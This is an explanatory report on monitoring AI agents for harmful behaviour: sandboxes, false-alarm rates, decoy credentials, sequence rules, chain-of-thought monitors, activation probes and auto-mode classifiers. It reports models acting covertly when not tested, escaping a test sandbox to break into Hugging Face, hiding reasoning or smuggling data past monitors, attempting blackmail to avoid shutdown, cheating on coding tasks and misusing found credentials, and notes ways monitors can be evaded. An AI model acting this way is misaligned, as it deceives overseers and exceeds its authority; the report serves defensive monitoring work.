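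An agent's behaviour can be too varied to profile even when the agent has its own account. The security vendor Sysdig describes agents as general-purpose, with access patterns that nobody can predict from the program file alone and a range of legitimate behaviour that is very broad by design. A coding agent might repair a payment system one day and rewrite documentation the next, and that change could depart further from its history than an attack would. Sysdig uses this difficulty to argue for monitoring in the operating system's kernel, a product it sells, but such monitoring doesn't narrow the range of normal behaviour.

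A baseline also describes what an agent usually does, whether or not anyone authorised it. If the agent already deletes other people's branches while the monitoring software is learning the baseline, deletion becomes part of its normal pattern. A baseline may also miss the drift in Errico's example, where an agent moves from meeting preparation into confidential strategy documents. That agent searches email and opens documents every day, so the last search may look as normal as the first. A new model or skill can also suddenly change harmless behaviour and make the old baseline useless.

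### Sandbox runs and evaluation awareness

A sandbox is an isolated environment, often a virtual machine, where an analyst can run a suspect program without risking real systems. The analyst records the files it changes, the programs it starts and the servers it contacts, then compares this activity with the behaviour of known malware. An analyst can do the same with an agent by giving it a suspect skill, some invented files and a task. Taneja and Weber tested skills this way in disposable containers.

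Malware can defeat a sandbox by waiting for days or by checking whether it is inside a virtual machine. A sandbox test can miss an agent's harmful behaviour even if nothing tries to evade the test, because the same task can lead to different plans on different runs. If an agent forms a harmful plan with probability *p* on each run, the chance that it forms none in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a plan that appears in 1% of runs, ten test runs would miss it 90% of the time and 100 runs would miss it 37% of the time. An analyst would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An organisation that used the agent 10,000 times could expect about 100 harmful runs.

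That calculation assumes the sandbox resembles the place where the agent will work. An injected instruction to look for customer records has no visible effect in a sandbox that contains none. A clean sandbox run of money-radar, the skill that fetched its product list from its publisher's server, would have shown only the list the publisher was serving that day.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better as a result. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning sometimes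 mentioned that it was being evaluated, and the researchers found that this awareness lowered the rate of covert actions. The trained model may therefore take covert actions more often outside a test than the 0.4% figure suggests.

Evidence from 2026 suggests the same about a more capable model. In *Shields up* (2026), a guide to defending against attacks that use AI, Cisco infers from the behaviour in Anthropic's report on its Mythos Preview model that the model represents its situation internally, including whether it is being evaluated, and adjusts what it does to fit. This is Cisco's interpretation, and Cisco doesn't say how often recognising an evaluation changes the outcome. If this happens even sometimes, adding more runs won't fix the problem, because the model can recognise every one of them as a test.

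A sandbox for watching dangerous behaviour has to contain whatever behaviour it brings out, and that isolation can fail. Elastic Security Labs recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking ability exploited an unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages. They escaped the research environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for this test, so an ordinary agent would be less likely to do the same.

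### Rare harm and false alarms

The share of alarms that are real falls as harmful actions become rarer. Suppose an organisation's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It catches 90 of the harmful actions but also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, are real.

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the event is. Stefan Axelsson applied this to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and Its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999). He imagined a system that produces 1,000,000 records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion record and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, only about two-thirds of its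 alarms would be correct. He concluded that the false-alarm rate is the main limit on such a detector's usefulness.

The table applies his reasoning to the 1,000,000 agent actions, holding recall at 90%.

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
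| 0.001% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |

Better recall barely raises the share of alerts that are real. If the detector in the first row caught all 100 harmful actions, the share would rise only from 0.9% to 1.0%.

Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more harmful cases. Suppose each detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and they check 100 harmful cases and a million harmless ones. If their mistakes were independent, together they would raise 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones. The real number of false alarms would be higher, because detectors that watch the same agent are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Both would probably flag a harmless skill that decrypts browser logins, for example.

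Filtering out familiar activity before analysing the rest can help. Attackers use the download tools curl and wget to bring their programs onto a machine, but cloud servers also use them constantly for routine work. Elastic Security Labs' *ES|QL COMPLETION* describes running a wget detection rule, which wasn't specific to agents, on Elastic's own cloud systems for seven days. The rule extracted each download's destination, discarded known-good ones, removed secrets and sent the rest to a language model for a verdict. Only three destinations reached the model, and none led to an alert that an analyst had to open. This is good evidence that the filter removes noise, but it doesn't show how many attacks the filter would miss. For example, if an attacker hosted a file on an approved site, the filter would discard the download before the model saw it.

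An organisation can also judge whole sessions. Suppose the 1,000,000 actions made up 10,000 sessions, the daily number given in the podcast on Uber's system, and the 100 harmful actions fell in ten of them. A session-level detector with the same error rates would raise nine true alarms and about 100 false ones, so about 8% of its alarms would be real. An analyst could review these 109 alarms more easily than the 10,089 raised by judging each action separately. However, running a large language model over every session would be expensive, according to the podcast. A verdict at the end of a session would also come too late to prevent the damage.

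### Narrow jobs and decoy credentials

The false-positive rate can be much lower for an agent with a narrow job. An agent that reads invoices and enters them in an accounting system should use the same few tools in much the same order every day, so one unexpected request to the payroll database would stand out. The TechRadar piece gives a similar example of a finance agent that would normally use the accounting system but not the software development or human resources platforms.

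The operator of such an agent can often write the baseline by hand as a list of permitted systems and deny access to everything else. Monitoring is most useful where denying access would block legitimate work, for instance when the agent occasionally needs an unusual system. Monitoring still won't catch harm done through the agent's normal actions. If an attacker tricks an invoice agent into approving a false invoice, the agent uses the same tools in the same order as it would for a real one.

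Decoy credentials work with more varied agents. A decoy is a realistic password or access key that an organisation plants where an intruder might find it and never uses itself, so almost anyone who tries it is doing something wrong. The alarm doesn't depend on a model of normal behaviour, and harmless actions hardly ever set it off, which largely avoids the base-rate problem.

For agents, the alarm should go off when one tries to use the decoy key. Coding agents read configuration files in bulk, so a harmless one may well open the file that holds the decoy. Trying to log in with the key is much stronger evidence. In the case from Anthropic's log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. A decoy could have caught an attempt to log in with what it found. The agent had no hostile aim, but its operator would still want the alarm.

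Decoys detect only harmful agents that look for new access. An agent that deletes shared branches with the permissions it already has will never touch one. A capable model might also notice that a key looks planted and avoid it. An agent assigned to find leaked keys might test the decoy as part of its job.

### Rules over whole sequences

Many detection rules examine one event at a time. Help Net Security's *Agent Threat Rules* describes an open collection of more than 400 rules for agents. Each rule specifies an attack pattern and the input where it might appear, such as a tool call's arguments or a skill's instructions. Such rules are poorly suited to attacks in which each step is permitted.

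In October 2026, Cisco released Project Quarry as open source. *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks* (Townsend, 2026) describes it as a rule language for attacks that emerge only across sequences of harmless actions. Quarry reads a session's messages, tool calls and results in order. According to Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA*, Cisco modelled it on Snort, which applies shared rules to network traffic, and YARA, which does the same for malicious files.

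Goodtech gives the example of an agent that reads a file of credentials and then sends a request to an outside server. Either action may be allowed alone, but Quarry raises an alert if the request comes within four steps of the read. It turns each rule into a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as events arrive. For this rule, reading a secret starts the step count, and the automaton returns to its starting state if the count runs out without an outside request. A rule of the same form could detect a download followed by a command that runs the file, a pattern that Taneja and Weber's classifier misses.

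The order of events is still ambiguous. The harmless phone-calling skill that one scanner blocked also has to read its access key before contacting the phone service. Coding agents also use the network so often that a request would often follow a harmless read of a secret by coincidence. If each of an agent's steps had an independent one-in-five chance of contacting an outside server, this would happen within four steps of the read 59% of the time. An attacker could escape a four-step window by adding a few harmless steps, but widening the window to 20 steps would raise the 59% to almost 99%. The rule therefore needs further conditions, such as a list of servers that each secret may go to.

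Quarry can add conditions that depend on judgement. *ИИ-агент выполнял разрешённые команды, а в итоге проник в чужую инфраструктуру* (Antipov, 2026) explains that it combines exact checks on commands, text matches and the order of operations with classifiers and language models that assess suspicious instructions. It can also check images for text that an attacker may have hidden there. A classifier's mistakes carry over to any rule that relies on it, but also requiring a particular sequence of operations may filter some of them out.

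When a rule matches, Quarry returns the operations and text fragments that triggered it, so an analyst can check the evidence. Quarry doesn't block anything itself, but other software can use the result to warn, block or quarantine. Cisco recommends reviewing any rule that a language model wrote before letting it trigger a block. Quarry works on stored logs as well as running agents, so an organisation can count a new rule's false alarms on past sessions before using it.

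Cisco already uses Quarry in its AI Defense product but has not tested it on the real logs of the Hugging Face intrusion. Antipov reports that investigators reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions from that attack, most of which looked like ordinary operations. Cisco used the published timeline to work out where Quarry might have detected the attack, and Elastic mapped its own rules to it from public disclosures. These exercises identify steps that a rule could have matched, but they don't measure how often the same rules would fire on harmless agents. If that happened too often, analysts would have stopped reading the alerts.

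## Can the plan be read from the model's reasoning or activations?

A rule that monitors tool calls can trigger only after the agent has requested one. The company that hosts the model can look for signs of a plan earlier. Even a plan that exists only in runtime state may leave traces in the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally, or in the reasoning that many agents write out before they act. Chain-of-thought monitoring uses a second language model to check the written reasoning for these traces, while an activation probe uses a small classifier to check the activations.

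### Reading the chain of thought

In chain-of-thought monitoring, the host gives the second model the agent's task, its written reasoning and a description of what counts as misbehaviour. The second model returns a verdict or a score, and a high score can trigger a pause or a human review. Suppose an agent writes that it can't improve a program's performance and will instead edit the file that records the program's score. The second model can flag that sentence before the edit happens. Someone who saw only the tool call would see a file edit, which is routine for coding agents.

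Monitoring a model's written reasoning can reveal its plan only if the model works out the plan in the text and represents it accurately. A model does a good deal of computation before it produces each token, and if that is enough to settle on a harmful action, the reasoning may never mention it. A model may also write a legitimate-sounding reason for an action that had a different cause, which would mislead the monitor.

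OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares reasoning and actions as evidence of what a model has done. The company tested Astra, released in September 2026, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on evaluations that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. In each, a monitor had to answer a question about the tested model's behaviour: whether a planted hint had influenced an answer, which steps the model had taken to solve a problem, or whether it had cheated on a coding task. One version of the monitor saw only the task and the reasoning, another saw the actions and outputs but no reasoning, and a full-context version saw everything.

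OpenAI scored the monitors by g-mean², which is recall multiplied by the share of harmless cases the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one with 90% recall and a 10% false-positive rate scores 0.81. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions, and scores generally rose as the reasoning got longer. The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap, because an answer alone rarely shows whether a hint produced it.

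The gap may be smaller for an operator worried about deleted databases. OpenAI's tests indicate that a monitor can flag many highly destructive actions from the actions alone. Reasoning is more useful when a harmful action looks like an honest failure. For example, a model that sandbags, or deliberately does badly on a safety test, produces the same wrong answers as a model that can't do the work.

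### Why Astra is harder to monitor

Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the evidence it receives. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-authored a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo recounts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra then reported a decline in monitorability. Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what the reasoning contained.

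Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra often left out the evidence the monitor needed, and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. In several tests, the difference between Astra and Sol largely disappeared when OpenAI compared long reasoning texts of similar length. The model no longer wrote out its plan because it needed written reasoning less.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured this ability directly. It gave Astra mathematics problems to solve without written reasoning and estimated how long a person would need for problems that the model gets right half the time. The estimate was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

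In a few tests, longer reasoning didn't help. When OpenAI altered the information in some health questions, Astra's answers shifted, but its reasoning seemed to reach the new answer independently. On one set of coding tasks that the models could pass only by cheating, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol when OpenAI compared equally short pieces of reasoning. This was partly because Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol more often described it as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a monitor looking for an admission would miss the cheating either way.

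OpenAI also tested whether the models could follow instructions about their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and then gave the correct answer. Astra also sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI told it to avoid detection and, in one test, when OpenAI told it only that a monitor was reading its reasoning.

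There seems to be a limit to how much reasoning a model can hide. OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that normally take it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and asked it to work on them secretly during a software task. A full-context monitor looking for unrelated mathematics always noticed. If a harmful plan needs that much reasoning, the reasoning will probably still be visible. But deleting the wrong branch or using a credential found in a file needs very little reasoning, and operators see these kinds of mistakes most often.

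Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried about Astra's use of looped transformers, a design that reuses the same layers so that a model can do more computation before it writes anything. Their main fear was that other companies would take the design further until reasoning became completely opaque. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's architecture doesn't explain the model's greater control over its reasoning, but hasn't yet found the cause.

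Astra's actions, however, were easier to judge than Sol's. In one test, both models followed instructions to smuggle confidential figures out in a document. Astra usually put them in conspicuous coded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics. Astra got the better score because it hid the figures less well, so a more careful model may not show the same improvement. Astra's full-context score was still generally lower than Sol's.

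### The monitor OpenAI runs on Astra

OpenAI responded by monitoring more. Its system reads Astra's reasoning, actions and conversation together for signs that the agent is going beyond what the user asked. It covers most external use of Astra that involves tools. OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the system intervenes, because it runs alongside the agent and doesn't hold each action for approval. When it detects something serious, it can pause or end the conversation. Some requests reach OpenAI without an identifier that links them to earlier ones. For those, the system can send an alert but can't reconstruct the whole session or pause it automatically.

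Before release, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with simulated tools. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) at one of the two highest severity levels. In one flagged case, the user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in a service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service.

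These results come from the monitor, so the comparison is fair only if it detects misbehaviour equally well in both models. Astra's reasoning is less revealing, so some of the drop could come from the monitor missing more. The highest severity level is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Apart from alarms in tests that OpenAI staged to check the monitor, every alarm at that level has been false. Such plans are so rare that even a good monitor's alarms will mostly be false, which is the base-rate problem again.

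### How an activation probe works

A probe works directly on a language model's activations rather than its text. Activations are the lists of numbers, typically several thousand long, that each layer of the model produces at each token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces probing back to research from 2016 that used it to find out what information a trained model's layers contain. Researchers later used probes as safety monitors.

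To build a probe, a researcher collects examples with known labels, such as agent steps that followed an injected instruction and steps that did not. The researcher runs the model on each one and records the activations at a chosen layer and position, often the last token before the agent acts. A standard fitting procedure then finds the weights that best separate the two groups. For a new step with activations *h*<sub>1</sub> to *h*<sub>n</sub>, the simplest kind of probe computes

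*z* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*h*<sub>n</sub> + *b*

score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

Each weight *w* sets how strongly one activation counts for or against the harmful label. The constant *b* shifts every total by the same amount. The second line is the logistic function, which turns any total into a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives about 0.88 and −4 gives about 0.02. Together, the weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far a new step's activations lie along it.

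Researchers often train probes on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, but in real use nearly every step is harmless, so a score of 0.88 doesn't mean that the step has an 88% chance of being harmful. Operators therefore need a threshold, which they usually set by scoring harmless traffic and choosing a level that few harmless steps exceed.

Setting the threshold reliably takes many harmless cases. Suppose an operator wants a false-positive rate of at most 5% and sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* harmless cases. The true rate will be above 5% only if all *m* cases miss the highest-scoring 5% of harmless traffic, which has a probability of 0.95<sup>*m*</sup>. This probability falls below 5% once *m* reaches 59, which is the minimum that *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) requires. By the same calculation, a limit of 1% needs 299 cases and a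 limit of 0.1% needs nearly 3,000. The cases must also be independent, so 59 steps from one session would not count as 59 cases.

False alarms also accumulate over a session. If a probe flags 5% of harmless steps and the steps are independent, a harmless session has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm after 10 steps and a 64% chance after 20. Gao, who works at Alibaba Cloud, therefore recommends setting the threshold on whole tasks. The operator takes the highest score from each harmless task and counts how many of those scores would raise an alarm.

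Gao argues that a probe doesn't give a view of a model's private intentions. Once the weights are fixed, the text a model has processed determines its activations, so an ideal observer with all of that text could predict the model's behaviour just as well without the activations. Real monitors aren't ideal, and a probe has the large practical advantage that the monitor doesn't have to repeat the model's computation. But a probe can't reveal a decision that the text and weights haven't yet determined.

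### A good result and a bad one

Gao tested probes on several tasks, choosing each threshold on data separate from the test cases. The best result with a clear false-positive rate came from predicting whether Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, would refuse a request. The probe used activations from before the model began its answer. On 762 requests that were not in the training data, it caught 70.7% of the refusals and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the other requests. A comparison monitor that used the words of the request and forecasts from a larger model caught 62.3% and wrongly flagged 3.3%. Gao had already seen earlier results on the same benchmark, so this wasn't a completely fresh test.

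This shows that activations can reveal what a model is about to do, and more accurately than a reasonable text-based monitor. But a refusal is easier to detect than a harmful plan, because it is a common, well-practised response that usually depends on a single request, while a plan may develop over many tool calls.

Results were worse on a test closer to an agent's work. Gao used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents with tools encounter planted instructions, and tried to predict whether an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B would carry them out. The probes read the activations just after the agent received the planted text, before its next action. Each case was up to ten attempts at the same task. The table gives results at two settings, which Gao chose to keep false alarms below 5% and 10% respectively.

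| Prediction and monitor | Caught, 5% setting | Wrongly flagged, 5% setting | Caught, 10% setting | Wrongly flagged, 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, text | 62.3% | 3.3% | 74.0% | 10.5% |
| Refusal, activations | 70.7% | 1.8% | 76.6% | 6.4% |
| Injected action, text | 5.3% | 2.7% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| Injected action, activations at last token | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| Injected action, average activations | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |

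The probe in the last row had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts, yet at the 5% setting it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the measure researchers usually report. It is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probe scored most harmful attempts above most harmless ones, but it also scored a few harmless attempts very high, and a threshold strict enough to exclude those excluded the harmful attempts too.

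The last-token probe had a different problem at the 10% setting, where it wrongly flagged 18.7% of cases. Gao calculated that chance alone would produce this many false alarms less than 0.2% of the time. The harmless tasks used to set the threshold probably differed from those in the test, and an operator would have the same problem whenever its agents began a new kind of work.

Gao's experiment used one small model, one kind of attack and 38 harmful cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance. It can't show that probes fail in general, and Gao doesn't conclude that they do. It is still a strong reason to distrust any probe whose developer reports only an AUROC.

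### Probes that learn the wrong thing

A probe learns whatever separates its two groups of examples, which may not be what the researcher intended. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security for agents, had this problem when it looked for a "misalignment direction". It gave the same prompts to a normal model and a version deliberately trained to misbehave, then calculated the difference between their activations. The prompts included questions about the model's wishes and ordinary requests for medical, legal and security advice. To test a new input, the researchers measured where its activations fell along that direction and compared the result with a threshold halfway between the two models' averages.

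Zenity Labs tested the direction on the data used to build it. They left out one example at a time, recalculated the direction and classified the missing example correctly every time. The researchers then made the normal model misbehave. In one test, they wrote a harmful opening to the model's answer and let it continue from there, a technique called prefilling. The direction didn't flag the model, even though the questions were of the same kind as before. In another test, they gave the model an agent's task in an environment that pressured it to misbehave, and the direction didn't flag the model before it acted.

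Zenity Labs concludes that the direction distinguishes between the two sets of weights. The weights were the only difference in its training data, which contained no misaligned actions. An operator instead needs a signal that changes with the agent's behaviour while the weights stay the same.

The researchers' next probe used activations from a single model. They prefilled part of a subtly harmful answer to each of 500 questions and used the probe to predict whether the model would continue the answer or correct itself. The probe had an AUROC of 0.80 and was about five percentage points more accurate than always guessing that the model would correct itself. But the question's subject (medicine, law or security) was almost perfectly predictable from the same activations, and the probe seems to have relied heavily on it. When the researchers trained the probe on one subject and tested it on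 another, the signal disappeared for five of the six train-test pairs.

They also looked at directions associated with emotions. In a test where an email assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, activation along the "desperate" direction rose just as the story escalated. They then compared two versions of the story that were identical for the first 12,704 tokens, after which only one escalated. The activations before that point were also identical, as Gao's argument implies, so activation along the direction reflected the story so far and did not predict the outcome. Adding the "desperate" direction to the activations raised the blackmail rate from about 5% to about 20%, but adding a random direction of the same size raised it to about 17%, and directions for cats and geography also raised it.

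Zenity Labs recommends building each agent's detector from that agent's own sessions and testing it across every kind of work the agent does. Zenity sells monitoring to each customer, so the advice suits its business, but the failed transfers support it. To follow the advice, an organisation would need labelled examples of its own agent misbehaving, and most have very few.

Other research has found much better detection of deception. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites AUROC values between 0.96 and 0.999 for a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model. It also points out that this work assumes an internal conflict, in which the model represents the truth while stating something else. An overeager agent that has misread the request and treats the deletion as part of the job has no such conflict, so there may be no deception for the probe to find. *AgentDecept* (2026)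 notes that performance also varies with the setting and the type of lie.

Asking the model a question may bring out a clearer signal. *Telling FIBS* (2026) inserts a follow-up after each of an agent's tool calls, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and uses the probe at that point. Detection of hidden side tasks improved with more training examples, up to 153,000. In one benchmark with long sessions, however, general questions produced false positives, and the follow-up had to be specifically about a hidden side task. An operator who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to expect can't ask such a precise question.

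### Words the model has not written

Every probe so far needed a researcher to decide what to look for and collect examples of it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs neither. The researchers applied it to Anthropic's models, looking for words that a model is ready to use, whether or not it writes them.

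To build their tool, the Jacobian lens, the researchers calculate how a slight change in a layer's activations at one token would alter the model's final layer at that token and at later ones. They average this over 1,000 prompts to remove effects specific to any one prompt, which gives a single matrix, *J*, for each layer. They then multiply new activations by *J* and apply the model's usual last step, which turns the final layer into a score for each token. This produces a ranked list of words.

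In the blackmail test, the list for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included "leverage" while the model was reading emails about the executive's affair, before it had written anything. In another case, an agent failed to find a bug in a program and decided to invent one. The list included "panic" as the agent changed course and "fake" as it wrote the word "add", before its text contained anything suspicious.

The researchers also tested models that other teams had trained to misbehave. One had a hidden aim of pleasing the system that graded its answers, and "reward" and "bias" appeared in its lists even for unrelated questions, such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared in the lists for a comparison model without that aim. Another model had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and its lists at the start of answers to ordinary coding requests included words such as "secretly" and "trick".

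The model also uses at least some of the information the lens finds. Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs of the test. When the researchers removed the directions for words such as "fictional" and "simulation", which reflected the model's awareness that it was in a test, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. This is stronger evidence than Zenity Labs had for its emotion directions, but the researchers compared the result with the unaltered model, not with a model that had the directions for unrelated words removed.

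Turning this into an alarm would take further work, because the lens lists concepts without showing how they relate to each other. It can't distinguish "I will deceive the user" from "this page is trying to deceive me". "Fake" appeared when an agent invented a bug, but "fake" and "fraud" also appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 correctly recognised planted search results as a prompt injection. An alarm on those words would go off for an agent defending itself, and might also go off for one reviewing insurance claims for fraud.

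Someone would also have to measure the detector's false-positive rate. The comparison for the cheating model used 40 coding prompts. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 40 harmless prompts, its actual false-positive rate could be as high as about 7%, by the same calculation that gave the minimum of 59 cases. A detector monitoring an agent that takes hundreds of steps in a session needs a far lower rate.

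Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that watching these words is enough to monitor a model. Their experiments show that well-practised computations can bypass this part of the activations, and habitual harmful behaviour might bypass it too. A plan may also not appear clearly if no single token names its main idea. They see the lens as an easy way to flag transcripts for closer review, and the case studies support that use.

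### Who can use these methods

The host of a model can use all of these methods, and probes add very little overhead. Gao found that recording one layer's activations added no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time, and 0.067% when it handled eight at once. Having a second large model read every session adds much more overhead. OpenAI combines the two approaches to stop people misusing Astra for dangerous work. In higher-risk uses, classifiers on the activations pause the output when it may be about to become harmful, and a separate check decides whether to block it, so a false alarm from the classifiers causes only a short delay. OpenAI has to train and adjust these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

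An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has the same access, but it needs staff who can build and test a probe. It would need to repeat the tests after changing models, and probably after giving the agent a new kind of work.

Customers of a closed model cannot probe its activations and see at most a summary of its reasoning, though even that may be missing. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Astra through the customer interface, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing from long simulated hacking sessions. The institute had intended to use those summaries for monitoring.

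Such a customer depends on the host's monitor. OpenAI lets enterprise customers receive its misalignment alerts automatically, so their security teams can investigate. It can't always explain an alert in detail, partly because it promises some customers not to keep their data. If the agent is probing an outside company's server, that company learns of an alert only if the host or the customer passes it on.

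## How is intent inferred from an agent's instructions and actions?

An organisation that can't read a model's activations or its full reasoning usually still has the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Intent inference uses these messages and calls to estimate what the agent is trying to do and whether anyone authorised it. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a second language model makes this judgement before many of the agent's actions take effect.

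### Three things called intent

"Intent" can mean the user's purpose, the authority the user gave the agent, or the agent's own goal. When a user asks an agent to clean up old branches, the purpose is a tidier codebase. The authority is what the agent may do to achieve that, which might be limited to deleting branches on the user's own machine. The agent's goal is what it is actually working towards, which could be the user's purpose, an attacker's, or something else.

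An overeager agent pursues the user's goal but takes actions the user didn't authorise, so a monitor that correctly inferred its goal would find nothing wrong with that goal. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a study of four coding agents, describes this as an authorisation risk because an agent can complete its assigned task and still do damage. Users rarely list the actions that are off limits, so the agent has to guess from context. By contrast, an invoice agent that an attacker tricks into approving a false invoice serves the attacker's purpose while using only the permissions it was given.

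A monitor cannot tell from an action alone whether the agent had authority to take it. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this problem in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. Each of its 50 scenarios has four versions that share the same operation, including details such as the amount and the recipient, and differ only in the evidence of permission. For example, a refund is allowed while the agent has an active delegation and forbidden once someone has revoked it. Two versions of each scenario are allowed and two are forbidden, so a monitor that always allows or always blocks is wrong half the time.

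### What actions reveal about a plan

Bayes' rule describes how much an agent's actions can reveal about its plan. In odds form, it is

posterior odds = prior odds × P(actions | harmful plan) / P(actions | legitimate plan)

Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999. The prior odds are the odds of a harmful plan before the monitor has seen any actions. The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the observed actions would be under each plan.

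Suppose a user asks an agent for a report on the company's customers. The legitimate plan is to find the customer file, read it, compress it and upload it to the company's own drive. The harmful plan is the same except that the upload goes to an outside server. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each is conditional on the earlier steps.

| Observed step | Probability under harmful plan | Probability under legitimate plan | Likelihood ratio | Odds of harmful plan afterwards |
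|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the customer file | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 to 999 |
| Read it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 to 999 |
| Compress it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 to 999 |
| Request an upload to an unfamiliar server | 0.9 | 0.001 | 900 | 900 to 999 |

The first three steps are equally likely under both plans, so they don't change the odds that the plan is harmful, and a hundred more shared steps wouldn't either. The fourth step raises the probability of a harmful plan from 0.1% to about 47%, but it is also the theft. A monitor that checks each request before it runs could still stop the upload, though it would have to act on roughly even odds.

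Some harmful plans show warning signs earlier because they include steps that most legitimate plans don't require, such as searching configuration files for other people's credentials. An attacker who knows about the monitor would delay such steps as long as possible.

The prior odds are hard to estimate too. *SNARE* (2026) found that 19.51% of harmless tasks triggered overeager behaviour in a set of coding agents, but it used scenarios designed to elicit that behaviour. The figure can't serve as the prior for ordinary work, where such behaviour is probably much rarer.

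A user who types "clean up old branches" might want branches deleted from the shared server, or only the local copies deleted. If both kinds of user are equally likely to type this, the instruction doesn't help the monitor tell which kind it is dealing with. Watching the agent more closely won't help either, because the missing fact is what the user wants. The monitor has to assume one reading or have someone ask the user.

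### How auto mode judges an action

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automatic check. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code starts in auto mode by default on every plan from version 2.1.283.

Auto mode allows most actions without sending them to the language model that does the checking. It first allows any tool on a fixed list of those that can't change anything, such as tools for reading and searching files. It also applies the user's rules about which commands to allow, but suspends any that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as blanket permission to run Python. It then allows edits to files inside the project folder, because routine coding is mostly such edits and the user can review them through version control.

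Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. The classifier is a language model (Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026) that works in two stages. The first stage produces a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to err towards blocking. If the output is no, the action goes ahead. If it is yes, the second stage rereads the same material and reasons about it before deciding. The second stage is slower and uses more compute, but it runs only on the small share of actions that the first stage flags.

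The harness passes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls to the classifier, but removes the agent's own prose and the tool results. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It removes the tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them and could influence the classifier. Anthropic also found that including both made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions.

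Suppose an agent reads a file that tells it to send the project's stored passwords to a web address for "validation". If the agent tries to do so, the classifier can block the request without receiving the file, because the request would send passwords to an outside address and the user didn't ask for that. A separate detector scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning to the agent's context when it finds something suspicious.

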